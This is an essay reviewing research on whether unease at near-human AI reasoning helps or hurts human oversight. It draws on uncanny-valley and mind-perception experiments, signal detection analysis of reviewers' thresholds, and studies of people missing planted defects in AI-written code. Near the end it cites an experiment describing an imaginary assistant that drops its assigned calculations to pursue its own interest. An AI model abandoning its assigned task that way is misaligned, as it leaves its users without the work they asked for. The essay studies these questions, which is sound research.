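# Does unease at near-human machine reasoning help or hurt human oversight?

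## What the unease is and what good oversight requires

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means people check what an AI system produces or does, and step in when it goes wrong. Much of what they now check is reasoning, such as a proof, a diagnosis with its grounds, or a plan for changing a piece of software. Some readers feel uneasy because this reasoning seems close to human but subtly off in its manner. Their unease resembles the discomfort people report at robots that look almost human, which roboticists have discussed since 1970 as the uncanny valley. Whether this unease makes anyone better at checking is an open question. It might help reviewers catch errors, put them off good and bad work alike, or help only until they get used to the machine.

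In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), the mathematician Najib Idrissi describes checking a promising machine-written argument by asking two or three other models to find what is wrong with it, then reading it critically himself. He does not treat the models' agreement as conclusive. Suppose the other models find nothing wrong. The prose is fluent and each step looks right, but the argument spends a page on an obvious point and half a line on the hard one, which no colleague would do. The reader cannot name a mistake but still has to accept or reject the argument.

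Readers do reject such work because of how it is written. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on the social network Mastodon, quoted Melissa Lee of Monash University about a senior colleague. OpenAI's AI had solved one of his favourite problems, but he found the paper unintelligible when he tried to read it. He told her that if it had reached him as a journal editor, it "would have gone straight into the bin". He was complaining about clarity rather than expressing unease, but the journal would still have lost a solution to a problem he cared about.

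In mathematics, a computer can check a proof regardless of how a reader reacts to it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. It was written as millions of lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Landymore reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that mathematicians could hardly read it, but two Lean organisations confirmed it the next day. A medical report or a change to a company's billing code usually comes with no such guarantee, so a person must still judge whether it is right.

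That judgement is not very good at present. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers had arranged for the agent's code to contain a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, and they had told participants beforehand that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5. The seven people who rated themselves advanced programmers did better, but still missed more than two in five defects.

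Dissanayake and colleagues counted errors but did not ask anyone how eerie the agent seemed. Researchers who study eeriness mostly ask about the feeling but do not count errors. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of eeriness and trust and found that most used still images or imagined scenarios, and that most measured trust by asking people about it. Rating one's trust in a picture of an android is very different from making a decision about a proof. Most of the evidence on how unease affects oversight is therefore indirect, because studies seldom measure both the feeling and the checking.

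### Unease and its neighbours

Unease, or eeriness, is the feeling that something is creepy or subtly wrong. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate their own feelings. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, for example, Gray and Wegner (2012) asked people to rate how "uneasy", "unnerved" and "creeped out" a machine made them feel, on scales from 1 to 5. They avoided the word "uncanny" because people use it less often and less consistently.

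Unease differs from dislike, since a person can find a chatbot tiresome without finding it creepy. In *Now you feel it, now you don't*, Quadflieg, Ul-Haq and Mavridis (2016) had people rate robots and humans in pictures of social situations, with separate scales for eeriness and likeability, and found that eeriness was a distinct response. It still seems related to practical judgement, because how useless the robots seemed was the best predictor of how eerie people found them.

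Fear of losing one's job is also different from this unease. Stein and MacDorman, in *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits* (2024), classify job loss as a practical threat, alongside a symbolic threat to human identity. A radiologist may worry a great deal about being replaced by software yet notice nothing strange in its reports.

The most important distinction for oversight is between unease and a reasoned judgement that the work is unreliable. A colleague can check a reviewer's objection that step three assumes what step five is meant to prove, but not her feeling that the argument is "off", though that feeling may be what sends her back to step three. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the general requirement that people who monitor AI agents at work need a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. Unease plainly responds to unusual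 actions, but it is much less clear that it responds to bad ones.

### From robot hands to machine minds

Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor in Tokyo, described the uncanny valley in a short 1970 essay. The English phrase came from a 1978 book by Jasia Reichardt, according to Kageki's interview with Mori, *An Uncanny Mind* (2012). In the authorised translation of the essay, *The Uncanny Valley* (2012), a graph plots people's affinity for an object against its human likeness. An industrial robot is near the origin, and a toy robot with a face and limbs is partway up the first rise. The curve drops below zero just short of full likeness and recovers only for something like a healthy living person. Mori's example from the bottom of the valley is a prosthetic hand with veins, fingernails and fingerprints, which seems real until someone shakes it and finds it cold and boneless.

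Mori offered no data for the uncanny valley. Stein and MacDorman describe it as a guideline for designers that he never intended as a scientific theory, and his essay does read that way. In it, he advises designers to aim for the first hill, where likeness is moderate and affinity is fairly high, rather than risk trying to cross the valley. Researchers later turned the idea into a hypothesis. In *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (2022), Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman found that 72 of 468 studies met their criteria, and that there was no consensus on theory or method.

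Mori also guessed that the feeling is part of our instinct for self-preservation, and a note to the essay specifies dangers close at hand, such as corpses and members of other species. That would make unease a warning about physical threats, and nothing in his guess implies that an overseer would also feel it at a false step in an argument.

Moving from bodies to reasoning requires an account of how people perceive minds. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 completed surveys in which people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot, on mental capacities such as feeling pain. Two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation. Experience, which accounted for more of it, is the perceived capacity to feel and sense, including hunger, fear, pain and joy. Agency is the perceived capacity to think, plan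 and exercise self-control. Respondents rated God high in agency and low in experience. Mind perception here means attributing mental capacities to a being, whether or not it has them.

Machine reasoning seems to display agency, which is a reason to doubt that it unsettles people. Gray and Wegner found that people felt uneasy about a computer described as feeling, but hardly at all about one described as planning. However, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) found that a planning robot also seemed eerier than a mindless tool.

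Stein and Ohler (2017), in *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, used the term "uncanny valley of mind" for the proposal that machines unsettle people when their minds, and not only their looks, seem too human. The leading explanation is that such machines threaten human distinctiveness by appearing to share the thought, emotion, empathy and creativity that people have long believed set our species apart. Stein and MacDorman trace the idea of humans as the "crown of creation" through three thousand years of Abrahamic religion. Grundke, Appel and Stein, in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities* (2024), note that the findings are mixed and that some people respond well to machines with advanced minds.

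This explanation raises a problem for oversight. If machine reasoning disturbs people because it threatens their standing, the best reasoning should disturb them most, and their unease would have little to do with whether the conclusion is true.

It is also unclear whether reading a chatbot's words produces the same reaction as looking at an android. MacDorman told Mesa, in an interview for *The uncanny valley, explained* (2023), that the response to a badly animated baby is visceral and automatic, whereas a conversation with a chatbot involves thinking and deliberation. He did not think the reaction to a chatbot was Mori's valley. Another researcher told Mesa that the two reactions were the same. Checking a proof is among the most deliberate kinds of reading, so findings about faces may not apply well to it.

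### What "near-human" means for reasoning

A robot's face can be called near-human when its measurements almost match a person's, but reasoning can't be measured on a single scale like this. Near-human reasoning combines language that sounds like a person's with a pattern of competence unlike any person's. People who write like specialists have normally learned the basics first, so readers take fluency as a sign that the writer knows them. A language model can write like a specialist and make a beginner's mistake in the same passage. It may also solve a hard problem correctly by a route that no specialist would take.

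The overseer often sees this in a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model produces before or alongside its answer. Either oddness in the trace or error in the answer can occur without the other. The Riemann proof was bizarre to read but correct. The defective code in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment looked finished but broke one of the stated requirements or failed on an unusual input. A reader guided only by oddness would have wrongly doubted the proof and had no warning of the defects in the code.

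### What the overseer has to do

An overseer is a person who must accept, reject or correct an AI system's output or action. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system, and intervening when there is reason to, in order to reduce the risks of using it for a particular task. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, once the rules for them apply. The paper treats detecting errors as only part of the job. In its most demanding form, oversight means stepping in on faulty outputs while leaving sound ones alone, because people who intervene can add mistakes of their own. An overseer whose unease leads them to overrule everything therefore doesn't make the system safer to use.

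*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and she could lose something. Reliance is behavior, such as following the system's advice. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, and a reviewer may find an argument unnerving but approve it because the deadline is tonight. So a study in which eeriness lowers reported trust does not by itself show that eeriness changes what people accept.

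Calibration is the match between how much an overseer trusts a system and how reliable it is. Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Trust also has to match reliability from case to case, not just overall. If a system produces 80 sound arguments and 20 flawed ones, a reviewer who knows these proportions might accept 80 of the 100 at random. Her acceptance rate would match the system's reliability exactly, but on average she would accept 16 of the 20 flawed arguments.

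### Three things unease could do

Give the same 100 arguments to a more attentive reviewer who feels no unease. Say that she rejects 10 of the 20 flawed ones and, by mistake, 8 of the 80 sound ones. (The figures are invented, to show what would count as help.)

Unease might make her appropriately sceptical, so that she rejects 15 flawed arguments but still only 8 sound ones. This could happen if the feeling made her slow down on the flawed arguments. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into repairs. A visible failure seems to make people more alert for a short time. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when a trouble-free task had come in between. Unease could help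 in the same way only if odd reasoning were wrong more often than ordinary-looking reasoning.

If it is not, the likely result is blanket distrust. The reviewer becomes more suspicious of everything and rejects the same 15 flawed arguments, but now rejects 22 sound ones as well. Counting only the flaws caught would not distinguish her from the sceptic of the previous paragraph. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models rather than people do the overseeing, uses signal detection theory to distinguish a judge who gets better at telling flawed work from sound work from one who demands less evidence before rejecting. Lee's colleague, with his bin, shows how the second might look in a human editor, since a reader who recoils from the style of machine-written mathematics will recoil from the correct papers too.

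The remaining possibility is that the reviewer trusts too much once her unease fades. Suppose the unease had been keeping her careful, and without it she rejects only 5 flawed arguments and 2 sound ones. The number of her correct decisions rises from 82 to 83 because she rejects fewer sound arguments. This is overtrust only because accepting a flawed argument can do far more harm than rejecting a sound one, for example when the argument is about a drug dose or a bridge.

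The unease can fade in two obvious ways. Designers can remove it, as Mori advised, though a smoother manner need not mean fewer errors. People can also get used to the machine. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Mesa reported that researchers expect repeated exposure to dull the uncanny reaction too, but Bilge Mutlu, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told her that his had only grown stronger.

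## How a feeling could sharpen or distort an overseer's judgement

An uneasy overseer would catch more errors whether the unease led to appropriate scepticism or blanket distrust. Researchers can tell the two apart using signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s and now applied to tasks such as screening baggage and reading mammograms. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it to study people who oversee AI.

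### Discrimination and threshold

In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy imagines someone on a foggy night who hears what may be footsteps and sees a vague outline. The theory assumes that she combines these clues into one number for the strength of the evidence that somebody is coming. The number fluctuates even when the scene stays the same, so an empty street sometimes produces a higher number than an occupied one.

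For an overseer, the number is how suspicious an output seems. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, because some sound arguments look dubious and some flawed ones look fine. In the simplest version of the theory, each group forms a bell curve and the curves have the same width. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is the level of suspicion above which the overseer rejects, measured from the midpoint between the centres. A negative c means that she rejects on weak suspicion. Two formulas follow:

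H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

H is the hit rate, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects. F is the false-rejection rate, the share of right outputs that she rejects. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ(z) is the proportion of the area under a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Researchers calculate d′ and c from the observed H and F: d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F), and c = −½[Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]. The attentive reviewer of 100 arguments, who rejected 10 of the 20 flawed ones and 8 of the 80 sound ones, had a d′ of about 1.3. Blanket distrust lowered her threshold, c, from about 0.6 to about 0 but left d′ at about 1.3. In small tests, a reviewer may catch every error, which makes d′ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends estimating d′ across several tests and applying a standard correction, which adds a half to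 the number of hits and one to the number of errors.

Now suppose that an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The formulas give these results for four imaginary overseers:

| Overseer | d′ | c | Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | Right outputs rejected (of 900) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0 | 69 | 278 | 691 |
| Appropriate scepticism | 2 | 0 | 84 | 143 | 841 |
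| Blanket distrust | 1 | −1 | 93 | 622 | 371 |
| Overtrust | 1 | +1 | 31 | 60 | 871 |

An experiment that showed people only wrong outputs would rank the distrustful overseer first, because she catches more errors than the sceptical one. Counting correct decisions is no better, because it ranks the overtrusting overseer first. Somebody who accepted every output without reading it would make 900 correct decisions, more than any of them.

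### The best threshold depends on costs

An overseer should reject an output when accepting it has the higher expected cost. Accepting costs her the probability that the output is wrong times the cost of a missed error. Rejecting costs her the probability that it is right times the cost of a false rejection. By Bayes' rule, she should therefore reject whenever this level of suspicion is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where

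β = (share right / share wrong) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a missed error).

With two bell curves of equal width, that likelihood ratio at suspicion level x is e raised to the power d′x. Setting it equal to β gives the best threshold:

c = ln β / d′

In the example there are nine right outputs for every wrong one, so a threshold of 0 is best when a missed error is 9 times as harmful as a false rejection. With d′ at 1, a threshold of −1 is best when a missed error is about 24 times as harmful. At that ratio, counting each false rejection as one unit of harm, the baseline overseer's mistakes add up to 1,022 units and the distrustful overseer's to 790. General distrust can therefore be rational, and it may even be too mild if the outputs are drug doses.

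If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold for the baseline overseer is about 2.2. She would then catch only four or five of the hundred errors, so there would be little point in employing her.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines over-reliance as a threshold for accepting the system's output that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. By this definition, judging whether an overseer is too distrustful requires knowing how often the system errs and how serious the consequences are, as well as how often she rejects its output.

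Better discrimination still helps more than a well-chosen threshold. An overseer with a d′ of 2 and the same 24-to-1 costs would set her threshold at −0.5. She would catch the same 93 errors as the distrustful overseer but reject 278 good outputs instead of 622.

So unease that only lowered the threshold might do some good if the threshold had been too high. Suppose a missed error does 9 times as much harm as a false rejection. If the overseer would drift from the baseline into overtrust without her unease, losing it would raise the harm from her mistakes from 557 units to 681. Her unease would be worth keeping, even though it didn't help her tell which outputs were wrong.

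Eeriness has no obvious connection with how much harm an error would do. People can find a chatbot that recommends restaurants creepy and a table of drug doses ordinary. They also tend to choose poorly when they deliberately set a threshold for raising an alarm. Landy gives the example of baggage screeners. Missing a bomb would be a catastrophe, which favours a low threshold, but bombs are extremely rare, which favours a high one. He cites evidence that people choose badly when one of the two possibilities is much rarer than the other. Anyone who checks a fairly reliable AI system for a rare but serious error is in much the same position.

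### Thresholds can move while discrimination stays put

The distinction matters partly because discrimination and threshold often change separately. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) analysed the answers of 290 people who judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some got no help, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and others got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Recommendations made people readier to say that a theme was present, and adding explanations to the recommendation produced the largest shift, 0.34 in c. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups.

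Participants' knowledge of the task predicted how well they discriminated, but not how much evidence they demanded. They were looking for themes rather than for the AI's mistakes, so the direction of the shift doesn't carry over to oversight. But the experiment shows that the way a system presents its help can change how much evidence people demand without changing their accuracy.

*Beyond Accuracy* found a threshold shift in a task much closer to oversight, though the overseers were language models. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. The researchers varied the accompanying account of how each recommendation had been checked, from no account to an elaborate one. The overseers caught almost every error whatever the account. But the most susceptible model wrongly rejected 58 per cent of correct recommendations with no account and 96 per cent with the most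 elaborate one. A longer account contains more claims to confirm, and some models apparently treated unconfirmed claims as false. The judgements of the two most advanced models hardly changed. The same long account might well make a human reader less watchful.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Most experiments on AI advice use other measures, closely related to H and F. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people relied on AI when they should. Thirteen reported over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, and eight reported under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Expressed as rates, over-reliance is 1 − H and under-reliance is F. In the example, blanket distrust cuts over-reliance from 31 per cent to 7 per cent but raises under-reliance from 31 per cent to 69 per cent. A study that reported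 only over-reliance would therefore show a large improvement.

Two newer measures cover only cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first, which excludes people who accept good advice merely because they had already reached the same answer. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the AI's correct one. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start with the correct answer keep it when the AI's answer is wrong.

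*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports figures of this kind from ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its correct advice in 34 per cent of cases and rejected its wrong advice in 80 per cent. They also rejected 66 per cent of the correct advice, so the 80 per cent mostly reflects people sticking to their own answers rather than vigilance. If rejecting wrong advice counts as the hit, the two rejection rates imply a d′ of only about 0.4 and a threshold of about −0.6. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time overall, so people missed many correct answers by keeping their own.

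These newer measures suit a dermatologist, who can look at a photograph and decide before she sees the AI's opinion. They are less useful for someone handed a forty-page proof, who has no answer of her own to switch from. For her, it is more natural to measure H and F over a mix of sound and flawed proofs.

Trust ratings cannot replace these measures. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may express great trust in a system just because it agrees with them. Lower trust in an eerie system could accompany any row of the table except perhaps overtrust.

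### When unease would be evidence of error

Suppose an overseer's suspicion is the sum of what she finds by reading and how uneasy she feels. If every machine-written output unsettles her by the same amount, her unease raises her suspicion of all of them equally, which has the same effect as lowering her threshold. If her unease varies between outputs but is unrelated to errors, it makes her judgement less accurate. Giving it the same weight as her reading would cut her d′ from 1 to about 0.7. At a neutral threshold, she would catch 64 errors and reject 326 good outputs, both worse than the baseline.

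As a clue, unease can raise d′ only if it is stronger for wrong outputs than for right ones. Even then, it might not help much. If an overseer combines two independent sources of evidence optimally, her d′ is √(d₁² + d₂²), where d₁ and d₂ are the values for each source alone. Suppose unease alone gives her a d′ of 0.5, so that a randomly chosen wrong output unsettles her more than a randomly chosen right one 64 per cent of the time. Combining it with the evidence from her reading raises her d′ from 1 to 1.12. She now catches 71 errors instead of 69 and rejects 259 good outputs instead of 278.

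For her to reach the sceptical overseer's d′ of 2, her unease alone would need a d′ of about 1.7. It would have to detect errors much better than her reading does, which seems unlikely.

People use feelings as evidence, often without deciding to. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore called this using feelings as information. On their account, a person judging something asks herself how she feels about it and treats the answer as a fact about the thing. This is often sensible, because the thing may well have caused the feeling. But she may also think it caused a feeling that came from somewhere else, an error called misattribution.

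Their best-known demonstration, *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), found that people who answered the telephone on sunny days reported being happier with their lives than people who answered on rainy days. The difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather, presumably because people then realised where their mood came from. The weather effect now looks doubtful. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) examined data from more than a million Americans and found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction. The general account has other support, but this study is weak evidence for it.

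An overseer can easily misattribute her unease. A proof may unsettle her because of its prose, because she knows that a machine wrote it, or because the machine seems to have a mind, which is one leading explanation of eeriness. She may also be tired. Each of these could make a step in the proof feel wrong, but none is evidence about whether it is. Warning her about misattribution may not solve the problem, because she may then attribute all her unease to the odd prose and dismiss the part that the step did cause.

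### What deviations people react to

Whether unease tracks errors depends on what triggers it. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, compared nine families of theories about the trigger. In perceptual mismatch theories, it is a combination of features that belong to different categories, such as a robot's head with a human voice. In atypicality theories, it is a strong departure from what is normal for a category. Configural processing theories are more specific: the trigger is a departure from the familiar arrangement of features, which people take in as a whole. For example, a face looks grotesque when its eyes and mouth are turned upside down, but viewers hardly notice the change when the whole picture is turned upside down, because they no longer see the arrangement in the usual way.

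Diel and MacDorman showed 136 people pictures of faces, cats, houses and other things, some of them altered. The explanation based on configural processing predicted eight of the nine significant effects, as did a version of the atypicality explanation in which human likeness makes the reaction stronger. The mismatch explanation predicted six, and the one based on uncertainty about an item's category predicted three. The researchers warn that these scores depend partly on which hypotheses they chose to test.

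An argument can contain something like a mismatch, such as a beginner's mistake surrounded by a specialist's vocabulary. Unease might then point to an error, since the mistake is part of the mismatch. But a correct proof with oddly placed emphasis could also cause unease, because it violates the reader's expectations about how mathematicians write, even though those expectations have nothing to do with whether the proof is correct.

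Familiarity with a category seems to make such violations more disturbing. Diel and Lewis (2022), in *The deviation-from-familiarity effect*, tested this with greebles, computer-generated objects with a body and a few protruding parts. One group of students spent about an hour a day for five days learning to tell individual greebles apart, and another group had never seen one. Both groups then rated the eeriness of normal greebles and of greebles whose parts the researchers had moved. The untrained students found the two kinds about equally eerie, while the trained students found the distorted ones much eerier, by 1.2 standard deviations. The study had only 45 students, and among the trained students, those who had learned the greebles best did not give higher eeriness ratings. Still, the researchers assigned the training at random, so familiarity with normal greebles very probably caused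 the difference.

Faces show a similar pattern. Diel and Lewis (2024), in *Rethinking the uncanny valley as a moderated linear function*, had 120 students rate real, cartoon, drawn, computer-generated and robot faces as the eyes and mouth moved progressively out of place. They also measured how much worse people were at recognising each type of face upside down, a common sign of specialised perception. The more specialised people's perception of a type of face, the more sharply its eeriness rose with distortion. On this view, Mori's valley appears because people are most sensitive to small faults in the most human faces. The researchers measured specialisation but did not create it, so the greeble study is better evidence that specialisation causes the effect.

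If this applies to reasoning, specialists should feel the most unease, since they know best how a human argument normally goes. That would help oversight, because specialists are also the people one wants checking proofs and diagnoses. But training made the students sensitive to distorted greebles, which depart from a norm without being mistaken about anything, whereas an overseer needs to notice falsehoods.

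The closest of these experiments to reading is less encouraging. In *The uncanniness of written text is explained by configural deviation* (Diel and Lewis, 2022), 50 students rated sentences from the *Epic of Gilgamesh* in English, Icelandic and Babylonian cuneiform. Shifting and tilting the characters made the sentences eerier, even though the wording stayed the same, and the effect was about twice as large in English as in cuneiform. In another task, the students took longer to read sentences with two possible meanings than plain sentences, but did not find them any eerier. An ambiguous sentence is not necessarily false, and nobody in the study was checking an argument. But if unease at machine reasoning works the same way, the surface of the text will trigger it more readily than a flaw in the logic will.

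### Whether discomfort makes people think harder

Unease could also help even if it didn't indicate which outputs had errors, by making the overseer read more carefully and so find them herself. If she had unlimited time, it wouldn't matter which outputs unsettled her. With a fixed number of hours, any extra minutes she spends on an unsettling output have to come from the others, so unease again helps only if it is more common with outputs that contain errors.

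The best-known support for this idea came from *Overcoming Intuition* (2007), by Adam Alter and colleagues. They gave 40 students three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Of the students who read the problems in a clear font, 90 per cent got at least one wrong, compared with 35 per cent of those who read them in a faint, hard-to-read font. The researchers concluded that a sense of difficulty makes people distrust their first answer and think analytically.

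The result did not hold up. Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues combined the original experiment with 16 others, for a total of more than 7,000 participants, and found no benefit from the difficult fonts (*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, 2015). Designers probably can't make people more careful by making text unpleasant to read.

Eeriness might still prompt careful thought even though difficulty failed to, because the two are different. In the *Gilgamesh* experiment, Diel and Lewis also timed people as they copied out the English sentences. Sentences that took longer to copy tended to seem eerier, but sentences with crooked letters were clearly eerier than normal ones without taking significantly longer to copy. The failure of the font studies therefore doesn't prove that unease cannot prompt careful thought, though it removes the most striking reason to expect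 that it does.

Work on mood and lie detection is somewhat more favourable. In *On being happy and gullible* (2008), Joseph Forgas and Rebekah East used short films to put people in a happy, neutral or sad mood, then showed them recorded interviews in which people truthfully or falsely denied a theft. Sad viewers were more sceptical of the denials and better at detecting the lies, while happy viewers were more trusting. Greater scepticism would catch more liars even if sad viewers were no better at telling lies from truth, as it does for the distrustful overseer in the table. But Forgas and East concluded that sadness had improved accuracy, which they attributed to people paying closer attention to details when their mood is low.

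The films had nothing to do with who was lying, so the viewers' sadness could not have been a clue. If they really did get better at telling liars from truth-tellers, they must have watched or listened differently. An uneasy overseer would need the same kind of benefit, but eeriness is a different feeling from sadness and may make a person want to stop reading altogether.

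## Experiments on which machine minds unsettle people

To study whether machine reasoning makes people uneasy, psychologists have mostly described a machine's mind to people and asked how they feel about it.

### A computer that plans and a computer that feels

In the best-known of these experiments, Gray and Wegner recruited 45 people, 19 years old on average, at subway stations and university dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each read about an imaginary supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. Some read that it was like a normal computer but much more powerful, some that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions, and some that it could control itself, plan ahead and act independently. On a five-point scale, unease averaged 3.27 for the feeling computer, 1.36 for the planning computer and 1.22 for the ordinary one.

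The planning computer hardly bothered readers, even though they had taken in its description. They rated its agency at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 1.83 for the ordinary computer. An AI system that writes proofs or plans changes to software is much more like the planning computer than the feeling one. If the result holds for such systems, an overseer who finds one unsettling must be reacting to something other than the mere fact that a machine is reasoning.

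The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of planning. Each description had about 15 readers. Readers rated the planning computer slightly more unsettling than the ordinary one, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations, but a comparison of groups this small would detect a real difference of that size less than one time in five. It is safer to conclude that these readers found a computer that feels far more unsettling than one that plans.

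Gray and Wegner explained the result by what people expect of machines. Some machines in 2012 already planned and acted on their own, so another one would not seem strange, but people think of feeling as something that machines lack. In another experiment, they showed 44 people a picture of a man and described his mind. The man scored 2.88 for unease when described as unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear. He scored 1.98 when described as unable to plan or make goals, about the same as when described as normal (1.88). People expect other people to feel, and they found it creepy when someone didn't.

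If broken expectations cause the unease, machine reasoning could still produce it. Most people expect a computer to do arithmetic correctly. A model that solves a hard integral and then adds two numbers wrongly behaves like neither a computer nor a mathematician, and a reader might well find that unsettling. The Delta-Cray description mentioned planning and self-control but no mistakes.

If a model writes in its reasoning trace that it is worried about a step, a reader may also believe that it feels worry. People do draw such conclusions from slight cues. In their remaining experiment, Gray and Wegner showed 120 people a 12-second film of a robot called Kaspar, either from behind, with its wiring visible, or from the front, with its humanlike face visible. Although nobody told them that Kaspar could feel anything, those who saw the face credited the robot with more capacity for pain and fear,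 though not with more agency, and found it more unnerving. The scores were low, at 1.77 with the face and 1.32 without, and the experimenters knew which film each person was watching.

The machine's job may matter too. Quadflieg and colleagues cite work by Adam Waytz and Michael Norton in which a robot supposedly capable of emotion seemed less eerie as a social worker than as a data analyst. Most systems that need an overseer do work closer to the analyst's. A machine's statement that it is worried could therefore seem stranger in a financial audit than in a conversation about grief, even though it would be little help in judging whether the audit's figures were right.

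### Larger experiments with described minds

Stein and Ohler tested whether beliefs about a machine's mind could unsettle people when they had a character to look at. They used virtual reality headsets to show 92 people a conversation between two digital characters. Everyone saw the same scene, as Digital Trends reported, but the researchers described it differently to each of four groups. The descriptions varied in whether a human or a computer controlled the characters, and in whether the conversation was scripted or generated by an artificial intelligence. People found the characters eerier when they believed the characters were autonomous AIs.

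Because the scene never changed, the characters' looks and words cannot explain the difference in eeriness. Part of people's unease came from how the conversation was labeled, which makes unease a less reliable way to detect errors. An overseer nearly always knows that a machine wrote the report she is reading, so she may bring some of this unease to every report. However, the experiment can't separate unease at machine thinking from unease at machine feeling, because the characters showed empathy in the conversation.

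In a study by Appel and colleagues, readers found a robot with feelings eerier than one that could plan, and the planning robot eerier than a mere tool. Gray and Wegner's experiment was probably too small to detect the difference between the planning robot and the tool. Taylor and colleagues also found, in a study of smart speakers, that an ability to feel was eerier than an ability to think. So machines that can think probably unsettle people somewhat, but less than machines that can feel.

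In the largest of these experiments on eeriness, Grundke and colleagues gave the robot both abilities at once. They had 391 people in Germany and then 617 in the United States read about a robot called Ellix. In one version, Ellix had self-control, morality and memory, could plan ahead, and was acquiring algorithms that would make it truly feel hunger, fear and pleasure. In the other, it was a tool that carried out instructions. On a seven-point scale of eeriness, the German readers rated the robot with a mind 3.38 and the tool 1.91, a difference of 0.98 standard deviations. The American readers rated them 3.78 and 2.40, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The researchers had registered their predictions and analyses in advance, so they are unlikely to have found the result by trying many analyses.

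These effects are large, but much smaller than the original one. Describing the Delta-Cray as able to feel had raised unease by half the scale, while giving Ellix both thoughts and feelings raised it by about a quarter of the scale. Small experiments often exaggerate real effects, and the original experiment may have done so.

The descriptions of Ellix also show how hard it is to describe a mind without describing something else. The text about the tool described it several times as obeying people, while the robot with a mind acted independently. Some readers may have reacted to the loss of control, which is a different and more practical worry than unease about the mind itself.

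In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) tried to test autonomy and sentience separately. In four experiments, they told 2,702 people about Corion, an imaginary assistant that did calculations and searched for information. In the autonomous version, Corion switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations. In the sentient version, the breeze gave it intense pleasure.

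Two of the experiments, with 2,192 participants in total, varied both autonomy and sentience. Autonomy made people think of AI as more harmful, while sentience made no difference. The effect of autonomy was tiny, accounting for about 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's ratings in the larger experiment.

This is almost the opposite of the Delta-Cray result, where feeling mattered and planning hardly did. The most likely reason is that the researchers asked a different question. Pauketat and colleagues asked whether AI might harm people, including future generations, not whether Corion was creepy. Someone can think an assistant that drops its work to read about the wind is dangerous without finding it eerie, or find a computer's hunger creepy without expecting it to do any harm. The judgement about danger is more useful to an overseer, because an assistant that abandons its task has in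 fact gone wrong.

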